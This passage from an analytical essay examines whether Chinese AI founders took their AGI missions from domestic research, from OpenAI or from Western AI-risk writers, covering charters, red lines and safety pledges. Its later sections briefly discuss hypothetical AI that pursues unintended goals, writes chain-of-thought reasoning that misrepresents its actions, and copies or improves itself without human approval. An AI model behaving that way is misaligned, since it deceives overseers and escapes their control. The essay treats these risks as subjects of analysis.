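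Qian finds similar ideas across Chinese AI today, among company founders, academics and scientists close to the state. She describes a common path in which a model first learns to handle images and sound as well as text, then learns how the world responds to its actions, and finally acts through a robot and learns from the results. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that AI cannot keep improving itself from existing data alone, because such data contain only what people have already expressed. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, thinks robots are crucial to understanding the physical world, though he expects large models to remain the core. Many American labs instead expect AI to improve itself mainly by writing code and doing AI research.

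Qian explains the preference partly by China's shortage of computing power. If AGI will come mainly from AI that automates its own development, then whoever has the most chips will probably get there first, and Chinese companies have far fewer than American ones. Chinese researchers therefore have an incentive to favour theories in which chips matter less and other resources, such as robots, matter more. China has a large manufacturing base in which to build and use robots, and local governments already pay for training centres where hundreds of them practise real tasks and produce data that no text collection contains. A slower path also gives Chinese chipmakers time to catch up. Qian thinks that the shortage, the state's interest in practical uses and sincere belief probably developed together, and doesn't treat the theory as a mere excuse.

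The chip shortage can explain why the embodied path has become popular, but it can't be the source of the idea. The United States first restricted sales of its best AI chips to China in autumn 2022, two years after Zhu founded his institute and decades after Zhang Bo took up the subject. Chinese researchers did feel some scarcity earlier. Tang complained in his podcast interview about a lack of powerful chips, but he responded by building larger language models on a national supercomputer, not by turning to robots.

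The embodied path is the best evidence that Chinese scientists had their own conception of AGI, but none of the three companies' founders began with it. Liang and Yang both started with language, and Liang now puts robots last. Zhipu comes closest, since a robot is the final stage before AGI in Tang's 2024 slides, but the company has bet mainly on coding. Zhu has criticised the approach the three companies share. In *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Yuan (2025) reports him saying that it is a misconception to equate general AI with big data, big computing power and large models. He called the 2023 contest among Chinese language models imitation driven by capital, and wanted China to pursue "small data, big tasks" instead.

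### Whether the aim was Chinese too

Analysts in Washington noticed much of this research before the boom. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), which set out to identify who in China was working towards general AI. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* then reviewed scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were on routine applications, but the review found a significant body of work, spread over many institutions, on technologies that could lead to AGI. It concluded that China's claims to be pursuing AGI were genuine.

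These studies are good evidence that China had the people and the skills. They are weaker evidence about aims, because researchers use the same techniques whether they want AGI or better translation software. The *Cognitive AI* review also rests on the premise that the government announced in its 2017 plan that it intended to build AGI, although the plan's wording more probably meant general-purpose AI.

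An aim that predates ChatGPT does not necessarily predate OpenAI, which has said since it was founded in 2015 that it exists to build AGI safely. BAAI opened three years later. Du reported that its leaders could hardly speak for five minutes at their 2021 conference without mentioning OpenAI, and that BAAI saw itself as "the OpenAI of China". WuDao officially started about four months after GPT-3. Tang told Eye on AI that he planned first to follow GPT-3 and DALL-E, then to build something comparable with OpenAI's work, and finally to build the best. He added that his team was still learning from American and European experts. A slide in *Super intelligence*, the later deck from his laboratory, is headed "OpenAI has led AGI research".

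Tang could have learned the method from OpenAI but already had the aim. AI researchers have wanted to build machines that think since the field began in the 1950s, and any student of the subject in Beijing or Hangzhou would have met the idea in a textbook. Zhang Bo and his colleagues took human intelligence as the standard independently of OpenAI. Before OpenAI, few people anywhere had made that ambition the declared purpose of an organisation and then spent heavily on large models to achieve it. BAAI did so by 2021, following OpenAI's example.

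Chinese research therefore explains much of how the companies came to exist. Without Tang's laboratory and BAAI, Zhipu would not exist, and Yang would have had fewer colleagues to recruit and less experience training large models. It explains less about why the founders chose AGI, and almost nothing about Liang, who worked outside that network and credited AlexNet and GPT-3. The case would be much stronger if a business plan or pitch from Zhipu's first year named AGI, because Tang would then have committed a company to the goal before he had seen from GPT-3 how to pursue it.

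## The case that the missions copied OpenAI

OpenAI had named AGI as its purpose for seven years before ChatGPT made the company famous at the end of 2022. By May 2023, Liang had founded a company with the same purpose, which his hedge fund had announced in words that partly match OpenAI's mission statement, and Yang had left his old firm to start Moonshot. Zhipu is older than both, but it went on to release a counterpart to almost every OpenAI product. On this view, the missions may not need an explanation specific to China. The founders saw a start-up with an extravagant goal produce the most talked-about technology in the world, and they copied both the goal and the technology.

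A company can copy OpenAI's goal, vocabulary or methods without copying the other two. It can train models the way OpenAI does without caring about AGI, or talk about AGI the way OpenAI does without meaning much by it.

### The race to found "China's OpenAI"

The clearest imitator was Wang Huiwen, a retired co-founder of the food-delivery company Meituan. On the evening of 11 February 2023 he posted an "Artificial Intelligence Manifesto" on the messaging app WeChat, offering to invest $50 million and asking for no salary or title. According to EqualOcean's *Meituan Co-Founder Rushes to ChatGPT Trend, Investing USD 50 Million to Start*, he first wanted to join somebody else's team. The next day he ruled out existing companies, and on the morning of 13 February he said he would build China's OpenAI.

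Wang didn't claim to understand the technology. *Meituan's Co-founder Aims to Build OpenAI-style Company in China* (Sun, 2023) reported that his retirement interests had been blockchain and Web 3.0 (a blockchain-based version of the internet), and that his only judgement about AI so far was that he must take part. Venture capital firms still committed $230 million. In late March, his company, Light Years Beyond, bought a maker of software for training neural networks. Meituan bought Light Years Beyond at the end of June, four days after Wang resigned from Meituan's board because of his health. The company was four months old and had about 70 staff, according to TechNode's *Meituan purchases co-founder's AI firm Light Year* (2023). Meituan refunded the investors, so nobody found out whether the plan could have worked. Liang told Yu in 2024 that he admired Wang for taking the losses himself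 so that everyone else could walk away.

Many others joined the rush. Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search engine Sogou, started Baichuan with $50 million and released an open model by June. He told Bloomberg that everyone had heard "the sound of the starter pistol". In the same article, The Star's *China lures billionaires into race to catch US in AI* (2023), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua estimated that as many as 50 Chinese firms were working on large language models. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, wanted to build a Chinese ChatGPT and a set of productivity tools around it. TechNode's *Who's who* (2023), however, quotes Zhou Bowen, who had run AI at the online retailer JD.com, saying that China's answer to ChatGPT didn't necessarily need "an OpenAI imitator".

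DeepSeek and Moonshot both date from these months. High-Flyer announced its AGI plan about two months after Wang Huiwen's manifesto. *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks* (Xu, 2023) dates the announcement to 14 April, while Yu dates it to 11 April. The fund's managing director, Lu Zhengzhe, then had to explain on WeChat that it would not use AGI for trading, because AGI was "much more useful and valuable" than that. High-Flyer named the new lab DeepSeek in May. Yang started Moonshot in early 2023, when investors were approaching anyone with a record in AI. Wang Changhu, a former head of ByteDance's AI lab, said dozens of investors contacted him in a single day.

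The timing is good evidence that ChatGPT prompted both companies, but weaker evidence that it inspired their missions, because most founders in the rush talked about products and catching up with the United States. Even Wang Huiwen's announcement, as Sun reported it, was about money, shares and hiring. He wanted to copy OpenAI as a company, which he could do without believing in AGI. ChatGPT explains why so many firms began training language models in the same spring, but not why Liang and Yang said they were doing it to reach AGI.

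### What Yang and Liang admired

Yang has come closest to naming OpenAI as a source of his ideals. In the February 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said he hoped Moonshot would combine OpenAI's "technology idealism" with ByteDance's business philosophy. He saw merit in the Asian attitude to commerce, because a company that ignored commercial value would struggle to make a great product, or even to improve a great technology. He was contrasting the two companies' values, and thought OpenAI had the idealism but not enough interest in business.

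Yang also admired OpenAI's foresight. By 2018, he said, it had committed to what it believed was the right path, and it then spent years building up its abilities. He concluded that an AGI company needs its own "tech vision". It has to anticipate what GPT-5 and GPT-6 will be and start building the foundations before anyone has proved that they work, or it will always be a follower. In his view, a company can't follow OpenAI's example by making the same bet, because OpenAI succeeded by making an early bet of its own.

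Yang thought that OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 3, was at least a generation behind its rival Midjourney, and that OpenAI's long-context ability was not the best available. He also wanted a model that knew each user's history, whereas ChatGPT gave everyone much the same answer to the same request. These are a competitor's remarks, but they fit his theory that a newcomer could still beat OpenAI.

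Liang told Yu in 2023 that DeepSeek would replicate GPT-4 while researching its remaining mysteries. He thought replication was fairly cheap, because a company could use public papers and open code and need only a few training runs, or just fine-tune an existing model. Research cost more because it required many experiments and comparisons, and better people. He chose to do research despite the cost, but he still defined it by reference to OpenAI's model.

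When Yu pressed Liang on the commercial case, he cited OpenAI again, saying its early investors hadn't thought about returns and had invested because they wanted to. He later pointed out how much OpenAI had spent before its breakthrough. High-Flyer had bought most of its chips by then, so OpenAI's example wasn't the source of Liang's interest in AI, but it gave him a precedent when people told him the plan made no business sense.

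By 2024 he was less impressed with OpenAI. He told Yu that it was "not a god" and couldn't always stay in front, and that ChatGPT had come from there partly by historical accident. He also said ChatGPT had discouraged investors and big companies in China, who decided that the gap was too big and that they should build applications instead. He was exaggerating, given how many firms were training language models in 2023. But many of them did retreat to applications, and a founder who only wanted to follow fashion would have joined them.

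### Products and methods

Zhipu followed OpenAI's products most closely, and Tang advertised the fact. His 2024 lecture slides pair ChatGPT with ChatGLM, DALL·E with CogView, Codex (which writes computer code) with CodeGeeX, WebGPT (which searches the web) with WebGLM, GPT-4V (which handles images) with GLM-4V, and GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users customise) with GLMs. Tang also drew a timeline that puts OpenAI's releases above his own team's.

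The gaps between the releases were short. OpenAI announced DALL·E in January 2021, and Tang's team published its CogView paper in May. ChatGLM came out less than four months after ChatGPT, and the GLMs about two months after the GPTs. Tang also measured success against OpenAI's model. One slide gives GLM-4's results on six tests of tool use as a percentage of GPT-4's, ranging from 97.8 percent on a set of difficult mathematics problems to 116.4 percent on web search.

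Maginative's *Zhipu AI Unveils Next-Gen Foundation Model GLM-4* suggested that Zhipu's strategy might simply be to reproduce OpenAI's work and win the Chinese market with it. When Zhipu added video calls to its chatbot app, letting users ask about what the camera showed, KrASIA's *Zhipu AI brings GPT-4o-like model to China with video call integration* compared the feature to OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to To Vima, Tang saw himself as competing with OpenAI's Sam Altman long before the contest between American and Chinese AI made headlines.

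But the slides also show where Zhipu departed from OpenAI. Tang presented ChatGLM as an open alternative to ChatGPT, made because OpenAI had turned its techniques into "a secret to all". He published the weights of GLM-130B and of a small version of ChatGLM, though he kept GLM-4 closed. He also demonstrated an assistant that could change a phone's display settings when asked. OpenAI didn't release a tool that could operate a web browser in a similar way until January 2025. Tang's interest in AGI was older than most of these products, so they can't have given him the goal. He could still have decided that the quickest way to make progress was to match OpenAI one product at a time.

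Moonshot and Zhipu may also have copied from American models directly. Anthropic has accused both of large-scale distillation, which means asking a rival's model hundreds of thousands of questions and training a new model on the answers. Neither company has commented, according to To Vima. Even if the accusation is true, it has no bearing on whether they copied their missions, because a company with no interest in AGI would have just as much reason to distill a rival's model.

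DeepSeek has the best answer to the charge of copying methods. Yu said in 2024 that DeepSeek had the idealism of the early OpenAI, and asked whether it would also stop publishing its models, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral had. Liang said it would not. He argued that secrecy protects a company only briefly when a technology is changing fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy wouldn't stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's protection was a team that kept learning. He added that technologists enjoy being followed, and called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". DeepSeek has kept publishing its models since then.

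The models also support his view. DeepSeek's memory-saving design for V2 began with one young researcher's idea and took a team several months to make work. Liang said that no one on the V2 team had returned from overseas. An AI researcher told Yu that most companies drop such ideas at the planning stage because they lack confidence. To Vima reports that Moonshot's later models use variants of the same design, so by then Yang was borrowing from DeepSeek as well as American companies.

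Liang made his broadest denial at the investor meeting in May 2026. In Momentum Works' translation of the transcript, he says that DeepSeek has "no model to imitate" and chose each step by weighing the pros and cons in its actual circumstances. But this was part of his answer about Bell Labs, which concerned how DeepSeek organises itself, and he wasn't asked where he got the goal of AGI.

### OpenAI's five levels

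In 2025 Zhang Fan, Zhipu's chief operating officer, adopted a piece of OpenAI's vocabulary outright. Speaking at a technology fair, he said that Zhipu aligned itself with OpenAI's scale of five levels on the way to AGI. TechNode's report of the talk dates the scale to 2023, but it became public in July 2024, after OpenAI had shown it to its staff. The levels are:

1. chatbots, which can hold a conversation;
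2. reasoners, which solve problems about as well as a highly educated person;
3. agents, which act on a user's behalf;
4. innovators, which help to invent things;
5. organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

In TechNode's report, Zhang Fan's version runs from basic dialogue to "collective intelligence". The phrase loosely fits OpenAI's fifth level, and it also fits the teams of "digital employees" that Tang described to his staff a year later.

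Zhang Fan presented the scale as one of the known directions in AI, then said the whole industry had difficulty turning intelligence into productivity. He said Zhipu would do this by supplying models and working with partners who knew particular industries, because he thought it took at least five years to understand any one of them. The company had begun the process of listing its shares that April. To an audience of businesspeople and investors, the scale made Zhipu's sales plan look like a step toward AGI.

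Zhipu's leaders don't seem to have used OpenAI's scale as a working plan, since they presented two others of their own. Tang's four stages, which end with a robot, were on his slides before OpenAI's levels became public. Zhang Peng described five levels in 2026, ending in full consciousness, but only reasoning is also on OpenAI's scale.

### The Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI set out its mission in its 2018 Charter, which explains what the mission is for and what it commits the company to. Comparing the Charter with the Chinese founders' statements therefore gives a better idea of what they took from OpenAI than comparing the companies' products does.

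The closest match to OpenAI's wording is in High-Flyer's announcement of April 2023. In Baptista's translation for Reuters, the fund promises to devote itself to AI technology that "benefits all of humanity" and to "explore the essence of AGI". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". High-Flyer may well have borrowed the phrase, but a translator who knew OpenAI's wording might also have chosen it, and Chinese officials often speak of benefiting all mankind. The aim to "explore the essence of AGI" isn't in OpenAI's Charter, which aims at a good outcome. It expresses a wish to understand, the motive Liang gave Yu a month later.

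OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". None of the founders has adopted this definition, though they could have if they were working from OpenAI's text. Liang's test of whether a model can do an office employee's job comes near it.

OpenAI promises in the Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Liang made a similar point to Yu in 2023, saying he wanted even small apps to have cheap access to large models so that a few people and companies would not monopolise the technology. Yang has also warned about control by a few. But the Charter also says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity, and no Chinese founder has made such a legal-sounding promise. The closest they have come is restraint, such as Liang's low prices, which he can abandon at any time.

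In the Charter's oddest commitment, OpenAI says it will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI also counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps somebody else build safe and beneficial AGI. These clauses follow from the fears about AI that led to OpenAI's founding. Nothing in the Chinese founders' statements resembles either clause, and Tang told his audience in January 2026 that he hoped the next paradigm would come from Zhipu. His 2024 slides do list "SuperAlignment", though he attached no promise to it. The term comes from the same fears about AI, and is OpenAI's name for its work on keeping superintelligent systems under human control.

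The Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" to deal with AGI's effects on society. The Chinese founders all want to be at the cutting edge too, but for other reasons. Liang, for example, wants China to stop relying on other countries' inventions. OpenAI also wrote in 2018 that it expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot have published their best models.

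The ambition to build AGI and the hope that everyone would benefit reached China without the Charter's definition of AGI or its limits on OpenAI's own conduct. Anyone could have picked up that much from OpenAI's reputation without reading the Charter. OpenAI has since moved away from those limits too. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) keeps the mission sentence but doesn't promise to stop competing. It says only that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further. Altman also calls OpenAI's old nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) judged that the new text gives AGI itself less weight.

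### Whose goal it was

Zhu Songchun, the head of BIGAI, thinks Chinese AI has copied America's underlying ideas as well as its products and slogans. Yuan reports that in January 2025 Zhu argued that science and technology have always had a "U.S.-dominated narrative". In AI, he said, this narrative presents data, computing power and chips as barriers other countries can't overcome. As a result, he argued, people and companies elsewhere lose confidence and invest less, capital flows to the United States and funds more research there, and the gap widens until the narrative looks true. He wanted China to end its dependence on foreign ideas as well as foreign technology.

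Zhu didn't name Liang, Yang or Tang, and his institute works on a rival approach, so he has an interest in the argument. Later that month, DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company using large language models could get over some of those barriers. But Zhu could still claim to have been right about Liang, who by 2026 was blaming China's lag on a shortage of computing power, which is very close to the narrative Zhu was complaining about.

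Liang and Zhu have both complained of imitation, and neither objects to AGI as a goal. Liang wants Chinese companies to invent better ways of building large language models, while Zhu wants them to question whether large language models are the right approach. Zhu's own institute shows that a Chinese scientist could adopt the goal of AGI with little influence from OpenAI.

Liang barely explained why he had chosen AGI. He told Yu in 2023 that High-Flyer had already tried many fields, that AGI was probably one of the hardest things it could do next, and that the question for him was "how, not why". A year later he added that the hardest problems attract the best people. Difficulty would have been an equally good reason to choose fusion power or new drugs. Liang knew AI far better than either, but OpenAI had also just made AGI look like something a company of his size could attempt.

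His remark that ChatGPT came from OpenAI partly by accident gives us a way to test how much the founders owed to OpenAI. If Google had released the first successful chatbot, Chinese companies would have had much the same technique to copy. They would also have known that DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, was aiming at AGI, but a laboratory owned by one of the richest companies in the world would have been a discouraging example for a start-up. Wang Huiwen would have had no successful start-up to promise a Chinese version of. Yang would have lost the idealistic half of his formula for Moonshot and possibly the investors as well. Tang would probably have gone on talking about machines that think, as he had in 2021, though perhaps from his university and not as the founder of a listed company. Liang's case is the hardest to judge, because he already had the chips, the money and the curiosity,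 and may have needed nothing from OpenAI except proof that language models were the place to start.

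## The case that the missions descend from Western ideas about AI risk

OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI partly because they feared what would happen if somebody else built it first. They had picked up much of that fear from a small group of writers who argued that AI beyond human level could wipe out humanity. If the Chinese founders took their goal from OpenAI, these writers may have helped to create three more companies that are trying to build AGI, even though they wanted the world to approach it carefully. The evidence for this account is good up to the founding of OpenAI, but the link to the Chinese founders is mostly inference.

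### The writers and DeepMind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher, was one of the first people to take the idea of superintelligent AI seriously. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the subject to a much wider audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Both argued that a superintelligent machine could destroy people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and the machine could take the many resources that people use. Bostrom also argued that the first project to build such a machine might gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else.

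In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist, and two colleagues were looking for money to build AGI, at a time when few people were interested in AI of any kind. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times account based on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that all three men had a connection to Yudkowsky, and that he introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm put £1.4 million into the company, DeepMind, and became its first major backers. The founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world from AI's risks because they understood them.

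Hardly anyone disputes that Yudkowsky played a part in the funding, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also mentions it. His influence on the goal is less certain, because Hassabis already wanted to build AGI when he met Thiel. Hassabis had also been preparing for the meeting for a year, so he might have found the money some other way.

About two years later, Elon Musk told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars so that people could escape the dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who shared the risk writers' worries, also invested through his fund in the company's second and third rounds.

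These fears also affected the sale of DeepMind. When Google and Facebook tried to buy the company, Hassabis and his partners demanded that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions, and they sold to Google, which had offered $650 million.

### The writers and OpenAI

In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. That May he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and treat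 safety as a basic requirement. Musk agreed to everything, and they announced OpenAI in December. The emails became public years later, during Musk's lawsuit against the company.

Musk gave the jury a more dramatic version in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he traced OpenAI's origins to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for favouring people over digital life. Metz and colleagues place that quarrel at a party in July 2015, but Musk had already accepted Altman's proposal by then. He also had a legal interest in the story, because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose. Still, Altman's emails show the same fear of AI and of Google, and he wrote them long before the lawsuit.

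In a February 2023 post, reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had got many people interested in it and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing him, since Yudkowsky had spent the previous months warning that people like Altman would get everyone killed. That makes the praise somewhat weaker evidence, but the same doubt doesn't apply to Altman's enthusiasm for Bostrom in 2015.

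Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a book about OpenAI, is more sceptical of the fear. She told Big Think that the company grew out of both concern for civilisation and a desire to beat its competitors, and that its mission is partly a marketing story. The emails support her on the rivalry. In his first message to Musk, Altman expressed the fear of AI and the wish to get ahead of Google within a few lines of each other. But the two motives are hard to separate in someone who has read Bostrom, because the belief that the first AGI will decide humanity's future gives an ambitious person a respectable reason to want to build it first.

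People worried about AI also helped build GPT-3, the model that most influenced the Chinese founders. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on large language models up to GPT-3, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that Yudkowsky's ideas helped inspire. He left after trying to get the board to push Altman out, and in 2021 he and about 15 others founded Anthropic to build AI under tighter controls. But Amodei might have built GPT-3 even if he hadn't feared AI, since many researchers wanted bigger language models.

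### An example without its reasons

Liang, Yang, Tang and Zhang don't seem to have credited Yudkowsky or Bostrom. They talk about GPT-3, ChatGPT and OpenAI's foresight. The risk writers influenced OpenAI, and OpenAI influenced the founders, but it doesn't follow that the writers' ideas influenced the founders.

People can copy an institution without sharing the idea that led to it. Offices in Beijing close on Sundays because of a Christian custom, but few of the people who get the day off think about church. Similarly, AI risk may help explain why there was an AGI company for Yang to admire in 2023, while explaining almost nothing about why he admired it. So the missions could descend historically from ideas about AI risk even if the founders don't believe those ideas.

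The founders' fundraising shows that they followed the Western example with little of its original reasoning. Hassabis and his partners used the sale of DeepMind to limit what the buyer could do with AGI. In 2026 Liang had even more leverage with his investors and used it to keep control of DeepSeek. ChinaTalk says he demanded complete trust from investors so that nobody would dilute his vision. Nothing in the leaked transcript suggests that he asked for an ethics board or that anyone offered one.

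The founders' support for open models is a more complicated case. When OpenAI launched, Musk and Altman promised to distribute the benefits of AI as widely as possible, so that no single company would control it. Within days, a blogger sympathetic to the risk writers attacked the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagined leaders who, pleased that no country can monopolise nuclear weapons, send every household instructions for building one. Both hemispheres blow up within a week. Somebody emailed the essay to Musk in January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that sharing everything in the meantime helped with recruitment.

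OpenAI did become secretive, though by then it also had commercial reasons. Tang and Liang have both objected to that secrecy, so they prefer OpenAI's original promise of openness to the change that a risk writer had asked for. Liang's and Yang's worry about a few companies controlling AI may come from OpenAI too, but a newcomer to the industry could easily decide on his own that monopolies are bad.

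### The warnings in Chinese

The warnings did reach China. CITIC Press, a state-owned publisher, brought out a Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* in 2015, four years before Tang founded Zhipu. Any of the founders could have read it, and Liang may well have, given his curiosity about AI, but none of them seems to have mentioned it.

Other channels opened later, when Zhipu and Moonshot were already in business and High-Flyer had announced DeepSeek. In June 2023 BAAI held a forum on AI safety and alignment at its annual conference, and Altman spoke to it by video link. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, began that October. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin started the dialogues with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart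 Russell of Berkeley, and five meetings had taken place by 2026. Yao and Zhang both work at Tsinghua, so by late 2023 people at Tang's university were taking the warnings seriously.

The most direct evidence that a founder had met these ideas comes from the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024. The participants wrote in a statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list of participants on the website of the American safety organisation FAR.AI, names Zhang Peng among the signatories, with his title at Zhipu. Liang and Yang don't seem to have signed any of the statements from these meetings. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, FAR.AI's account of the event, the scientists also discussed existential risk with senior officials and company heads,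 including Kai-Fu Lee, and the officials were enthusiastic about the statement.

Zhang signed a statement of "red lines" that AI should never cross. Silicon UK quotes one of them, that no system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This bears directly on Tang's plan of July 2026, which makes self-evolution, translated by TechNode as "fully self-training", one of Zhipu's main goals. People could approve each round of training, but the red line also requires human assistance, and a model that fully trains itself would leave people with little to assist. Zhang may not have seen any conflict, because the statement was aimed mainly at governments, according to the summary in AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024).

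In May 2024 Zhipu and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an agreement organised by the UK and South Korea, at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, the companies promised to be open about their approach to safety and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the 16. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that other organisations joined later.

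Signing constrained Zhipu very little, because the commitments are voluntary and each company judges for itself whether it has reduced the risks enough. It also put a Chinese start-up on the same list as the best-known American laboratories, which probably helped it as it looked for customers and investors. But a company that means to keep the promise must be willing to stop before it reaches AGI, and two years later Tang told his staff that anything short of the summit was failure. He was presumably trying to inspire them and did not intend to revoke the Seoul commitments, but if a dangerous model forced the company to choose, it would have to drop one of these two positions.

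Officials have taken up some of the same language. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, collected examples in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, called for a global framework for governing AI as soon as possible. MIRI wants governments to restrain AI and was looking for signs that China might agree, so it was bound to pick encouraging examples. Even so, these statements now give Chinese founders a domestic reason to talk about safety, whether or not they have read any Western books on it.

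In ChinaTalk's debate on whether China is racing to AGI, the Believer argues that the worries of Chinese thought leaders show they believe in AGI, since there is no reason to fear something you think impossible. That is a fair inference about those who worry, but believing in AGI doesn't imply worrying about it. Apart from the 2015 book, every channel described here opened after the founders had chosen their goal, or too close to that time to have influenced it.

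### What the founders say about danger

Liang has said the least about the dangers of AGI. ChinaTalk notes that they never came up in his four hours with investors. Investors may not have wanted to hear about them, but Liang volunteered plenty of other opinions. The stages he describes on the way to AGI include one in which AI develops its own successors, which is where a reader of Bostrom would expect the danger to begin.

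ChinaTalk suggests that a company that is behind has reason to hope the race is far from over, and that Liang may also be less worried about where it leads. His views on AI self-improvement offer another explanation. Altman warned in 2015 that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", leaving no time to correct mistakes. Liang expects the change to be gradual, so his silence on AI risk may reflect a considered opinion, though he hasn't explained it.

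Yang uses some of the vocabulary of AI safety, but for other purposes. In the February 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Overseas Unicorn asked him about interpretability, which means understanding how a model arrives at its output and which Anthropic had been emphasising. Yang said that interpretability was fundamentally about trust. He argued that nobody would need to interpret a model that never made things up, because its output would always be correct. He thought a model's written chain of thought already counted as a form of interpretability.

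This makes sense if the worry is that a chatbot will invent facts, but the risk writers worry that a system could be right about everything and still pursue a goal nobody intended. Its accuracy would make it more dangerous. It might also write out reasoning that doesn't match what it is doing, so reading its chain of thought wouldn't reliably reveal such a goal.

Yang said that alignment, the work of getting a system to do what people want, also follows a scaling law and can be solved as long as someone finds the right data. He expected that generating this data automatically could cut its cost by several orders of magnitude. Altman's 2015 post contains an objection. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, Altman had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways their makers didn't predict. More data helps only if someone can tell which behaviour it should reward, and that gets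 harder once a model can do things its makers can't check. Yang may have an answer, but he was discussing alignment as an engineering expense.

Overseas Unicorn also asked Yang whether he had considered the ultimate impact of AGI on society. He first discussed productivity, saying that software might one day have the intelligence of a million programmers. He also said that models would influence people's values, that fewer people might work purely for money, and that human life might move further into digital spaces. He didn't mention any danger. Elsewhere in the interview he predicted that models at the level of GPT-6 and beyond would evolve on their own and exceed the limits of human ability. He presented this as a reason why an AGI company doesn't need many employees, whereas Altman had described almost the same process in 2015 as a reason for fear.

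He came closest to discussing danger in January 2026, when he told the AGI-Next audience about Kimi's advice not to let fear stop progress. So he knows about the fears but doesn't think they are a good enough reason to stop.

Tang has moved further than the others. In a 2021 podcast interview, he exempted pre-trained models like his own from the warnings about general AI. He can't have kept that exemption, since Zhipu now pursues AGI through large pre-trained models. By early 2025, ChinaTalk was quoting him as saying that Zhipu was "conducting AGI-related research around superintelligence and superalignment". In the same passage he said he aimed to lead the world, so he may have borrowed OpenAI's term "superalignment" mainly to show that Zhipu was working on everything OpenAI was.

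Tang was more specific in his letter of July 2026. He listed "extreme safety governance" among Zhipu's priorities, called for superalignment again, and singled out mechanistic interpretability, which studies the logic behind a model's decisions, as a major direction for safety research. He treated interpretability as a way to find out whether a powerful model is safe, whereas Yang thought an accurate model would make it unnecessary. Anthropic gives a very similar reason for its own interpretability research.

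Tang also wanted Zhipu's systems to follow safety axioms that include national law. The risk writers would have found this odd, because their problem is how to make a very capable machine reliably obey any rule, whoever wrote it. A Chinese company has to consider whose rules its models follow, because the state decides whether its chatbot may be released. Baidu, the search company, had to wait months for a licence after demonstrating its chatbot in 2023. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so "safety governance" can include censorship and state security as well as the control of runaway machines. Tang's letter seems to contain both ideas, and he may see no need to choose between them, since a company that can't control its models can't make them obey the law either.

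Zhang Peng's signature in Beijing is the clearest endorsement of the risk argument by any of the founders, but he has said little since then to show that the risk worries him.

Zhipu is therefore the only one of the three companies that Western ideas about risk have clearly reached. Yet its mission is the easiest of the three to explain without them, because Tang was talking about machines that outperform people before there is any sign that he applied the warnings to his own work.

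### Whether the warnings advertised AGI

Bostrom himself described how a warning could backfire in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, which classifies the ways true information can do harm. One of these is the attention hazard. Drawing attention to an idea can be harmful even if the idea is already public, because people may not have noticed how potent it is. He gave the example of an enemy who has countless ways of doing damage and doesn't know which to try. If the enemy's targets constantly talk about defending themselves against viruses, they show him that viruses are worth investigating.

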